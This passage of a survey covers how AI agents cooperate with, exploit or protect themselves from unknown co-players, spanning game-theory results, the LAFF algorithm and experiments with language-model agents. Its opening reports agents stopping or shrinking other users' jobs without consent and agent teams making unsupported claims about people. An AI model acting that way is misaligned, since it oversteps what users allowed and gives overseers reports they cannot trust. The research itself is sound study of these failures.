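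Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing, and little of it came from exploitation in the sense used here. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four members to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. However, GPT and Qwen agents in the same setting stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, which a co-player would want protection from. The group usually scored higher in episodes where this happened, so protecting each user's jobs can conflict with maximising the total score.

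The group orders also offer evidence on whether agents' reports are reliable enough to base reputations on. Opus 5 teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of episodes, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 53%. Opus 5 itself judged the claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones. Still, if agents wrote each other's records, they could add unsupported claims like these without intending to deceive anyone.

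A single coordinator isn't always possible, since users may not want to share an agent with strangers or rivals. Better rules often closed the gap between teams of separate agents and a coordinator. In the software release, teams reached 97% of the best value, more than the coordinator had, when every agent knew the order of priority and a team leader announced at the start which change to drop. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%.

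Instructions were less effective in the group orders, where agents often checked out before reading a message containing the special request. House rules against checking out early and overriding others helped the Claude teams, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator and kept overriding each other. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the ordering system so that an agent could not check out until it had read its messages, and reran failed episodes. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the episodes without the change. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62% and 30%. Allowing only a team leader to check out made almost no difference.

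## What can be guaranteed against an unknown co-player

Contracts and reputation systems need somebody to run them. Where nobody does, a designer would ideally have a proof that the agent will do well with any co-player. The agent should be adaptable, meaning it learns to earn close to the most each co-player allows. It should also give co-players no reason to exploit it, but these two aims can conflict.

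The earlier game of Chicken shows the conflict. If the co-player always insists, an agent that learns its best response yields and gets 0.25 per round, while the co-player gets 1. If the agent insists too, both get 0.

Suppose the agent yields in only a fraction *y* of the rounds to a co-player that always insists. The agent then averages 0.25*y* and the co-player averages *y*. Taking turns would give each of them 0.625, so insisting is more profitable than taking turns unless *y* is at most 0.625. In that case the agent averages at most 0.16, which is below its security value of 0.25. The agent therefore cannot both get its security value from this co-player and make insisting unprofitable, so it needs a rule for when to give up reward.

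### A standard of fairness

DiGiovanni and Tewari propose such a rule in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*. Their standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution. It considers every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, including by taking turns, and picks the pair that maximises

min(u₁ − s₁, u₂ − s₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the average payoffs and s₁ and s₂ are the security values. The player who gains less over its security value therefore gains as much as possible. In Chicken, the solution is to take turns, which gives each player 0.375 more than its security value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 more.

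The egalitarian solution can differ from both mutual cooperation and the outcome with the highest total payoff. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each player receives 0.8 from mutual cooperation and 0.3 from mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator receives 1.8, while the cooperator receives 0.1 if it is the first player and 0 if it is the second. The total is highest when the second player always exploits the first, but this leaves the first below its security value of 0.3. Under the egalitarian solution, the players take turns exploiting each other and each average slightly over 0.92.

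A weakness of the solution is that it depends on the units of reward. Doubling all of the co-player's rewards in Chicken would leave its incentives unchanged, but the agent would get to insist in two-thirds of the rounds instead of half. DiGiovanni and Tewari assume that both players' rewards lie between 0 and 1, which sets a common scale but does not justify it.

Tossou and colleagues also designed an algorithm that learns the egalitarian solution when the payoffs are initially unknown. It guarantees a fair split only when both players run it. An agent facing an unknown co-player needs a way to enforce the split.

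### Enforcing the fair split

The agent can enforce a split by punishing departures from it, as long as the punishment outweighs the gain. If the agent punishes for *K* rounds, DiGiovanni and Tewari call a split enforceable when

*K*u₂ ≥ *K*s₂ + *r* + ε.

Here *r* is the most the co-player can gain in one round by departing from the agreed moves, and ε is a positive safety margin. The left side is what the co-player earns in *K* rounds of keeping to the split. The right side is what it earns in *K* rounds of punishment, plus *r* and ε.

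With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is enforceable when 3*K* ≥ *K* + 2 + ε, where *K* is the number of punishment rounds and ε is the required margin. As in Foolproof Cooperative Learning, one round of punishment only cancels the gain from defecting. Any positive margin therefore requires at least two rounds, which are enough for margins up to 2.

The agent needs no punishment phase in Chicken, because as long as it keeps to its half of the turn-taking, the co-player lowers its own payoff by insisting when it is the agent's turn to insist. A co-player that always insists averages 0.5, compared with 0.625 from taking turns, and the agent averages 0.125.

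### Non-exploitability as a matter of incentives

A bully is a co-player whose fixed strategy prevents the agent from earning close to its fair share, even with a best response. Press and Dyson's extorters are bullies in this sense. DiGiovanni and Tewari call an agent non-exploitable if a bully's long-run average reward against it can't exceed the bully's own egalitarian share. Whoever selects the co-player's algorithm then gains nothing by choosing a bully over an algorithm that accepts the fair split. Non-exploitability doesn't guarantee the agent any minimum reward against a bully.

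The formal definition is narrower than this description, covering only bullies that would earn more than their egalitarian share if the agent played its safest strategy. In Chicken, the safest strategy is to yield, so a player who never yields is covered. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safest strategy is to defect, which leaves any co-player with at most 1. No co-player is covered in that game, so even an unconditional cooperator satisfies the definition. DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm does better than the definition requires, because it starts punishing when its own rewards are too low.

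### How LAFF works

Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), switches between four sub-strategies:

- **Conditional Follower** learns a best response by Q-learning. If its average reward is below a chosen fair value, after an allowance for learning, it switches to the behaviour of the Egalitarian Leader.
- **Bully Leader** enforces the split that is best for LAFF among all the enforceable ones.
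- **Egalitarian Leader** plays its half of the egalitarian solution and punishes departures from it, for no longer than necessary.
- **Conditional Maximin** plays the strategy that guarantees the security value. If the co-player averages more than its egalitarian share, it switches to the Egalitarian Leader for the rest of the game.

LAFF tries them in a fixed order, each with a target for its average reward. The targets below are for the Prisoner's Dilemma with two rounds of punishment and a very small margin.

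| Step | Sub-strategy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Conditional Follower | 3.67 |
| **2** | Bully Leader | 3.67 |
| **3** | Conditional Follower | 3 |
| **4** | Egalitarian Leader | 3 |
| **5** | Conditional Follower | 1 |
| **6** | Conditional Maximin | None |

At regular intervals, LAFF compares its average reward since the current step began with that step's target. If the average falls short of the target by more than an allowance for chance and learning, LAFF moves to the next step and never returns. The allowance shrinks as the step goes on. Starting with the highest targets prevents LAFF from staying at a step that earns too little. If it stays at an early step meant for a different kind of co-player, it must be earning close to that step's target, which is at least as high as any later target.

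Suppose LAFF meets a co-player that plays tit-for-tat with occasional random moves. In step 1, it learns to cooperate and earns about 3, which is short of 3.67. In step 2, it tries to bully the co-player but fails, because the co-player answers defection with defection. In step 3, it learns to cooperate again and keeps doing so, because about 3 is now enough.

In Chicken against a co-player that always insists, LAFF passes through every step. It first learns to yield, but this earns it only 0.25, so it starts insisting on its own turns. It ends in step 6, where yielding would give the co-player 1, so it goes back to taking turns. The co-player gets 0.5 per round and LAFF gets 0.125, half its security value.

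### What the proof covers

The proof concerns regret, which is the total reward an agent would have earned at some benchmark rate minus what it did earn. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's average approaches the benchmark. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that this happens with high probability against four kinds of co-player:

| Co-player | What LAFF's average approaches |
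|---|---|
| **Fixed strategy with limited memory that allows LAFF its fair value** | The best response's reward |
| **Learner that accepts any enforceable split** | The Bully Leader's target |
| **Learner that accepts only the egalitarian split** | LAFF's egalitarian share |
| **Any other co-player that can't earn more than its egalitarian share while LAFF plays safe** | LAFF's security value |

LAFF is also provably non-exploitable whenever the egalitarian solution is enforceable. The exclusion in the last row is necessary because of the conflict in Chicken. A co-player that earns more than its share while LAFF plays safe might be a bully, so there is no guarantee that LAFF will keep playing safe against it.

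The result applies only to two players who know both payoff tables, see every move and share a public random signal for coordinating their turns. A co-player with a fixed strategy must have some chance of taking every action in every situation, which rules out exact tit-for-tat. Regret grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The bound also worsens with the number of situations LAFF must distinguish. With two actions per player and a memory of two rounds, there are already 1,024, because LAFF also tracks the random signals. The method as it stands is far from able to handle Cleanup or the Coin Game.

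LAFF protects itself but not its co-players. One of its sub-strategies, the Bully Leader, exploits learners that accept whatever they can get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, such a learner would get about 2 per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A designer who wants a helpful agent could leave out the Bully Leader, since the other three sub-strategies provide the protection against bullies.

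DiGiovanni and Tewari ran a tournament with LAFF and seven other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds. The table shows what some of the algorithms earned as first player against different co-players.

| Algorithm | Against Q-learning | Against LAFF |
|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| **LAFF** | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| **Q-learning** | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| **Forgiving tit-for-tat** | 0.59 | 0.61 |

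The best choice against Q-learning is Bully, and the best choice against LAFF is LAFF itself. LAFF therefore passes the incentive test within this pool, though another algorithm came close with 0.76. In the first column, LAFF exploits Q-learning almost as well as Bully does. Against Bully, LAFF averaged 0.49 as the second player while Q-learning averaged 0.63, so refusing unfair terms reduced LAFF's reward.

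LAFF's results fell short of the theory in three of the games, where its regret against some co-players kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the switching rules are hard to tune and that the games may have been too short. They did not train a new exploiter against LAFF, which Piche and colleagues did with language models.

### The grim trigger

Some of LAFF's assumptions about its co-players are unavoidable, even for a better algorithm. Powers and Shoham (2005), in *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory*, describe an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose co-player is either an unconditional cooperator, which always cooperates, or a grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever.

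The best response to the unconditional cooperator is to always defect, which earns 5 points per round, while the best response to the grim trigger is to always cooperate, which earns 3. Both types behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. If the co-player is a grim trigger, that one defection permanently ends cooperation, and the agent can get at most 1 point per round from then on.

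Choosing at random helps only partly. If the agent runs the test with probability *p*, its expected long-run average is 3 + 2*p* against the unconditional cooperator and 3 − 2*p* against the grim trigger. These fall short of the best response by 2(1 − *p*) and 2*p* respectively. The larger shortfall is smallest at *p* = 1/2, where the agent averages 1 point per round less than the best response against either co-player.

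This result rules out a guaranteed best response, but a helpful agent doesn't need one to cooperate fairly. An agent that never defects first gets 3 from both types and misses only the 2 extra points it could have taken by exploiting the unconditional cooperator.

Powers and Shoham suggest two remedies. A designer can use a weaker benchmark, the best the agent could still do after an arbitrary series of opening moves. Or the designer can assume that co-players forgive, for example because they play every action with nonzero probability in every situation, as LAFF's proof does. Forgiveness may still be slow. If a co-player that has started defecting has only a 1% chance per round of returning to cooperation, the agent has to keep cooperating with a defector for about 100 rounds to discover that it forgives. The number of opening sequences to explore also grows exponentially with the length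 of the co-player's memory.

### Partners that always forgive

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that an agent cannot learn to cooperate with every co-player that never holds a grudge. The result holds even when the co-players are willing to cooperate and the players have no conflict of interest.

In their game, each player picks one of *N* actions, and the agent gets 1 if the two picks match and 0 otherwise. The co-player is "open-ended", which means that past mistakes have no permanent effect. Whatever has happened so far, if the agent now commits to an action forever, its long-run average will be the same as if it had played that action from the start. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended co-player against which the agent falls short of the best single action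 by at least about

½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N*)²

per round. This is 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof considers what the agent does in the long run. With ten actions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent eventually settles on one action. The co-player picks at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches the agent only on the action that the agent was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps picking at random. The agent has at most about a one in ten chance of having settled on the right action, so it averages about 0.2 or less when it could have had 1.
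2. Suppose the agent never stops trying new actions. The co-player predicts how long the agent will stay with its current action, picks at random for slightly longer than that, and only then starts to match it. The agent almost always leaves too early and averages about 0.1, although any action would have paid off if it had waited.
3. If the agent leaves it to chance whether it settles, one of these two co-players still causes a substantial loss.

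Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the co-player in step 2 can always require a slightly longer wait than the agent allows. Earlier guarantees avoided this by assuming a limit on how long the agent must try a strategy before its results become reliable. Some ordinary learners, such as fictitious play, violate that assumption. Fictitious play responds to how often the agent has chosen each action over the whole game. If the agent has played one action for 1,000 rounds, it may need to play another for over 1,000 rounds before the co-player changes its response.

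The co-players in the proof are much stranger than a fictitious-play learner. They know the agent's algorithm in full and use this knowledge to avoid cooperating, although they would gain by cooperating if they shared the agent's goal. Some can't run on a computer, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable agent could succeed with every computable open-ended co-player. They suggest assuming that co-players adapt only when they expect to benefit, but don't offer an algorithm based on this idea.

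The theorem also doesn't affect the security value. In the matching game with ten actions, an agent that picks at random gets 0.1 per round whatever its co-player does. But no agent can guarantee itself much more than that with every co-player willing to cooperate.

### Regret when the co-player reacts

More recent work examines how much an agent must assume about a co-player to get a useful guarantee. Ordinary regret is a poor measure here, because it compares the agent's reward with what a different action would have earned if the co-player's moves had stayed the same. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate under payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each has a regret of 2 points per round for not defecting, so an agent that eliminates this regret learns to defect.

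Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose Repeated Policy Regret, which also counts how the co-player would have reacted to different play. By this measure, a tit-for-tat player facing another could have gained at most 2 points, by defecting in the last round, however long the game lasts. Earlier guarantees of this kind compared the agent only with a fixed action and assumed that its co-player hardly reacted to recent moves. Liu and colleagues compare the agent with strategies that respond to events, and they allow the co-player to react to recent moves.

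They prove that some restrictions must remain. The strategies used for comparison can't change too quickly, and neither they nor the co-player can have perfect memory. Another of their examples shows that limiting the co-player's memory to the last round isn't enough. In the first round, the co-player makes one of two special moves. In the second, it either copies the agent's first move or does the opposite, depending on which special move it made. It then repeats its second-round move forever. The agent's first move therefore decides whether the co-player cooperates for the rest of the game, but the agent must choose it without knowing which move leads to cooperation. The co-player only needs to remember the last round because its repeated move preserves the information.

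Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older events to fade, and give three algorithms. One needs a solver for an optimisation problem that may be intractable. Another is simple to run but targets a weaker form of regret, measured against changing the agent's strategy in only one round at a time. Its proof also requires co-players to react weakly to past events. With two players, no difference in those events may change the probability of any move by more than about 14%. A single cooperative move can then raise the co-player's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most about 7 percentage points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent gives up at least 1 point by cooperating and can expect back only about a third of a point, so it has no reason to cooperate.

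The remaining algorithm allows co-players to react much more strongly. It covers co-players that remember a fixed number of rounds and give every action at least some minimum probability, such as a tit-for-tat player that sometimes moves at random. But the co-player's strategy must change slowly, and after each round the agent must be shown the whole strategy, not just the move it produced. An unknown co-player would rarely reveal so much. Liu and colleagues add that minimising their form of regret without further assumptions is probably intractable. If all players could do it efficiently, they would find an equilibrium of the repeated game, which computer scientists believe is infeasible in general with three or more players.

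### Several learners and one manipulator

All of LAFF's guarantees concern a single co-player. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) studies several learners facing one strategic player, such as sellers with pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from them. The learners are non-manipulable if the strategic player can't do better by varying its behaviour over time than by committing to one fixed mix of actions.

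Non-manipulability is a different protection from non-exploitability. It prevents a co-player from gaining by steering the learning process, but not from committing to unfair terms at the outset. In Chicken, a non-manipulable learner can still yield forever to a co-player that always insists, because always insisting is a fixed strategy.

A single learner can prevent a strategic player from gaining by varying its strategy over time instead of sticking to a fixed mix of actions. To do this while keeping ordinary low regret, the learner needs low swap regret, which means that it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action. With several learners, low swap regret for each is no longer enough. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two learners both try to match the strategic player's choice of 0 or 1, and that player scores when their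 choices differ. If the strategic player alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to choosing at random and differ about half the time. If it sticks to a fixed mix, chance imbalances push both learners toward the same choice, so they differ less often. The advantage of alternating never disappears, although the proof guarantees only about 0.00001 points per round.

Collina and colleagues then construct algorithms that do protect the group. In every round, the learners all use the strategic player's past actions to compute the same equilibrium of an artificial game, and each plays its own part in it. They need no shared secret randomness and don't have to know the strategic player's payoffs, whereas LAFF has to know its co-player's. Each learner also keeps its swap regret low.

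The difficulty is that finding an equilibrium can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that no other design can avoid this in general. They construct a strategic player that can collect, in each round, whatever one of the learners could have gained by changing its action. The learners can keep this player's profit near zero only if they often play close to an equilibrium of their own game. Running the learners and watching what they play would then be a way to find equilibria of arbitrary two-player games. If the learners were fast, this would solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

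The protection also depends on every learner following the protocol. In an extended version, each learner checks whether its payoffs match the protocol's predictions and, if they don't, switches permanently to a standard algorithm with low swap regret. A learner whose partners deviate from the protocol therefore keeps its individual guarantee, but the strategic player may again be able to manipulate the group.

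## Telling exploitation from accident, and the cost of too much caution

Most guarantees against an unknown co-player assume that the agent sees what the co-player did and that the co-player meant to do it. In practice, moves can fail, messages can arrive late and help can go unseen. An agent then has to judge whether a bad result was exploitation or an accident. It keeps losing reward if it excuses an exploiter, but punishing a well-meaning co-player can end cooperation that both wanted.

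### One mistake between two reciprocators

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one of them defects by mistake. From then on, each copies the other's last move:

| | Round of the mistake | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player who slipped** | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 |
| **Other player** | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 |

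The players keep taking turns like this and average 2.5 each instead of 3. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the pattern as a deadlock with no real hope of escape. Only another mistake breaks it, and that mistake may lead to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. If both players make mistakes at the same rate, they eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25, the same as if they chose by coin toss. Making mistakes rarer delays this decline but doesn't change the final average.

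Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with some fixed probability and otherwise retaliates. The table shows long-run payoffs per round, with 1% of moves going wrong in the second column and no mistakes in the others.

| Chance of forgiving | Two such players, each | Agent against a constant defector | Constant defector | Most a selfish co-player can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (tit-for-tat)** | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
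| **10%** | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| **One third** | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| **50%** | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. When two reciprocators each forgive 10% of defections, each gains 0.66 points per round, and an agent that forgives at this rate loses only 0.10 per round against a constant defector. If the agent forgives more than a third of defections, a co-player can exploit it, because the 2 points gained by defecting once outweigh the risk of losing 3 in the next round. At 50%, a co-player that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.25 points per round, while the agent averages 2.

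*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) argues that the randomness makes it possible to be generous without being exploitable. The tit-for-tat variant that waits for two defections in a row before retaliating is predictably lenient, so a co-player that alternates between cooperating and defecting could exploit it thoroughly.

When mistakes are more common, an agent has to forgive a smaller share of defections to sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives the limit for a game in which players take turns to help each other. If a player gives up 1 point to give the other 3, an agent can forgive up to 67% of defections when nobody makes mistakes, but only 58% when 10% of moves go wrong. Once a third of moves go wrong, no strategy of this kind can sustain cooperation. Mistakes weaken the connection between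 what a co-player intends and how the agent responds, so the agent has to punish more reliably to deter deliberate defection.

### Judging intent from a record

Instead of forgiving at random, an agent can estimate what its co-player intends. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) compares two explanations of a record: the co-player means to cooperate but slips at rate ε, or it means to defect and slips at the same rate. The agent forgives *k* defections in *h* rounds if

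*k* < ½ (*h* + ln(π/(1 − π)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)),

where π is the probability it gave to good intentions before seeing the record. If π is one half, the agent forgives as long as fewer than half of the moves were defections.

The weakness is that the agent considers only two kinds of co-player, clumsy cooperators and clumsy defectors. A co-player that deliberately defects in four rounds out of ten looks more like a clumsy cooperator, so the agent forgives it. If the agent keeps cooperating, the co-player averages 3.8 points per round and the agent 1.8. Yet a cooperator that slips 1% of the time would defect four times in only about two of every million ten-round records. The agent would catch this exploiter if it also considered co-players that sometimes defect on purpose.

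A co-player that has acted selfishly can make its intentions clearer by giving something up, which is harder to fake than a friendly message. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a single demonstration with a language-model agent, in a game where each player picks a number and higher numbers are more selfish. When the experimenters raised the co-player's number to 5.625, the agent retaliated with 5. When they then lowered it to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

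### The Price of Paranoia

In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that common ways of making an agent cautious can destroy cooperation. They study a Stag Hunt in which hunting stag together gives each player 5, hunting stag alone gives −5, and hunting hare gives 2 whatever the other player does. If the co-player hunts stag with probability *q*, the agent can expect 10*q* − 5 from stag and 2 from hare, so stag is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 0.70.

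A co-player that is still learning has to explore by trying moves it doesn't currently rate highest. If it would otherwise hunt stag in 75% of rounds but chooses a quarter of its moves by coin toss, it hunts stag in only 69% of rounds, just below the threshold. The agent observes the moves but not the reasons for them, so it can't distinguish exploration from a lasting turn towards hare. The agent's updates make it less likely to hunt stag, and the two players can then drift to hare, as in the earlier Stag Hunt.

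A designer might respond by making the agent averse to risky returns, for example by subtracting β times the standard deviation from each action's expected reward. This makes matters worse. Hare always gives 2, so the penalty falls only on stag. With β = 0.5, the agent hunts stag only if its co-player does so at least 87% of the time. Ganguly and colleagues' published approximation puts this threshold at 72% because it divides by the range of payoffs one time too many. They are still right that the penalty raises the threshold.

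Their remedy, RATTL, leaves the agent's goal alone and changes how strongly it reacts. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its co-player hunts stag. After hunting stag itself, it multiplies its update by

τ = 1/(1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

Updates after hunting hare keep their full size. With β = 1, the agent learns at full speed from a co-player that always hunts stag, and at 80% of full speed from one that hunts stag half the time. The algorithm also raises β when rewards fall, so the agent reacts less during a disturbance.

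Ganguly and colleagues say that damping with β = 1 lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, although their formula gives 0.68. The update rule suggests that any reduction is temporary. The agent judges each reward against a benchmark, the average of its past rewards. If the benchmark is still 5 after a long run of successful hunts, both stag and hare are now disappointing by comparison, and damping shrinks the disappointment only for stag. The threshold then falls to about 0.63, but returns to 0.70 once the benchmark has caught up with current rewards. This temporary reduction is sensible because it carries the agent through a short disturbance without committing it permanently to an unreliable co-player.

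The experiments are harder to interpret. In the main one, agents trained for 3,000 episodes with a co-player that drew a new random strategy at every step. The agent with β = 1 settled on stag, and it still hunted stag more than 92% of the time with heavy noise added to the co-player's strategy. An ordinary learning algorithm hunted stag about 63% of the time without the added noise, and an agent with β = −1, which amplifies updates instead of damping them, mostly chose hare.

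However, a high rate of stag hunting doesn't necessarily show good judgement. If a co-player hunts stag half the time, an agent with the payoffs above gets 0 on average from stag and 2 from hare. Yet choosing stag raises the pair's average total from 0.5 to 3.5, because the co-player never hunts stag alone. Ganguly and colleagues score agents by the pair's total, so an agent can score well by sacrificing its own reward.

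A second experiment compared several attitudes to risk when 0%, 20% or 40% of the co-player's behaviour was noise. At 40%, the agents labelled risk-averse fell to choosing stag about 50% of the time, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. Ganguly and colleagues take this as support for their warning about risk-aversion. But β = 1 labels a failing agent here, whereas it labelled the successful agent in the main experiment. The risk-neutral agents' success also fits poorly with the prediction that such agents collapse.

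Neither experiment shows how RATTL would perform with another learner, because the co-players were sources of random noise. The experiments also don't test self-protection, because nobody in a Stag Hunt gains by defecting on a cooperator. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter could take advantage of the same damping. The agent would react at full speed to a constant defector, which is perfectly predictable, but it would react most slowly to a co-player that defected in half of its rounds.

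### Doubting a co-player's altruism

In the Stag Hunt, whether an agent cooperates depends on what it expects its co-player to do. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) argues that the same can be true of altruists in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this model adds the co-player's reward, multiplied by a weight *a*, to its own reward, as in the earlier analysis of fixed concern.

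His first result differs from the thresholds derived there, though the two can look alike. Those thresholds are the levels of altruism an agent needs before it cooperates with a co-player whose move it takes as given. Hashidate's result describes an equilibrium in which each player knows the other's altruism and both randomise. Each player's chance of cooperating has to leave the other indifferent between its two moves, so it depends on the other player's altruism. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a co-player with an altruism weight of 1/2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Any other probability would give the co-player a reason to stop randomising, so the 2/3 is not a reward for the co-player's kindness.

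The formula for this equilibrium also fails in some games. When fear outweighs greed, it gives two entirely selfish players a cooperation probability of 1, although each would always do better by defecting.

Hashidate's more useful result concerns players who don't know each other's altruism. If a player expects cooperation with probability *q*, it cooperates when its own weight is at least

[(P − S) + *q*K] / [(T − P) − *q*K], where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

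Setting *q* to 0 or 1 gives the two earlier thresholds. The sign of K shows whether greed or fear is the stronger motive to defect. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, fear is stronger. A player who expects no cooperation then needs a weight of 1, while one who is sure of cooperation needs only 1/3. If everyone's weight lies between these values, there are two equilibria, and the same people with the same payoffs can all cooperate or all defect, depending on which they expect from each other.

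A small amount of trust can move players away from the bad equilibrium, provided that they observe the results and adjust. In Hashidate's example, the weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. If players first expect 10% of others to cooperate, the formula implies that 14% will. If they then expect 14%, 20% will cooperate, and the share keeps rising towards full cooperation.

Doubt can also reduce cooperation. Hashidate models a player that distrusts its own belief and therefore plans for less altruistic co-players than it expects. In his example, the player believes that 64% of co-players are altruistic enough to pass a benchmark. It plans for only 57% when its confidence is 20 on his scale, 36% when it is 5, and 1% when it is 1. By his criterion, cooperation breaks down when confidence falls below about 10.3, even though the original belief was correct.

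But the payoffs in that example are 10, 5, 1 and 0, so greed is the stronger motive. By Hashidate's formula, a player here needs less altruism to cooperate when it expects less cooperation, so doubt should make it more willing to cooperate. The example relies on a shortcut from the equilibrium with known altruism, which he acknowledges is an approximation. His conclusion is more plausible when fear is the stronger motive. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, a player with a weight of 1/2 cooperates if it expects cooperation at least two thirds of the time. If it believes the chance of cooperation is 80% but cautiously plans for 60%, it defects.

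### Help that leaves no trace

An agent can also underestimate a co-player because it never sees what the co-player did for it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* isolates this problem in a grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 if both doors open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. The agent that later finds the key can't tell whether anyone has held it before.

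Agents trained with nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for teams, all opened both doors less often than agents moving at random. Telling the agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When agents were also shown their own last action, ordinary policy-gradient learners did much better than chance, though their results varied widely, while the three other algorithms tested still failed. An agent that remembers dropping the key can connect that action with the later reward.

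No agent in this game gains by keeping the key, so the failures came from learning, not selfishness. But a co-player waiting for the key would see no difference. Punishment is also a poor remedy, because penalising agents for holding the key after opening their door seemed to make them avoid the key altogether. A bonus for dropping the key at the right time sped up learning, but only someone who can see the hidden gift can give that bonus.

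The experiment suggests a limit for reciprocity algorithms that score a co-player by its visible actions, since they can't count help they don't observe. It doesn't measure mistaken retaliation, because its agents didn't judge or punish one another.

### Retaliation that arrives late

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata had pairs of language-model agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing a move every second. Each move took effect and became visible to the other agent after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The researchers told the agents about the delay and instructed them to maximise their own reward. They ran ten trials per delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4.

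Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The fall makes sense because, with a 5-second delay, a defector collects 2 extra points a second for at least 5 seconds before any retaliation can take effect. Delay also misled the agents about each other. In one trial, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its co-player was patient and wanted to keep cooperating, and then chose to defect.

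Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to fewer chains of retaliation, and a simple model in which agents mostly play tit-for-tat reproduced the same pattern. The length of the game may be part of the reason, because with a 20-second delay, 40 seconds pass between an agent deciding to defect and seeing the response, which leaves little time for repeated retaliation. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so by the time retaliation appeared, they could no longer see the defection that provoked it. In a longer game, retaliation that seemed unprovoked might do more damage.

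All the agents had the same assigned personality, which made them highly agreeable and quick to cooperate again. Less forgiving agents might not recover at all when delays are long.

### Long memories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that language models often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds, even though a longer record should help an agent distinguish an occasional accident from a habit. They had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. They tested seven open models, all released by 2025. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10.

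| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| **Llama-4-Scout, public goods** | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma** | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some memory is still necessary. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in only 36% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when given no history, and in all of them when given one past round.

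The problem comes more from the content of the record than from its length. In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. In an unaltered record, a defection and the retaliation it provokes stay visible for 80 rounds and give the model repeated reasons to defect again. Written reasoning often made this worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first.

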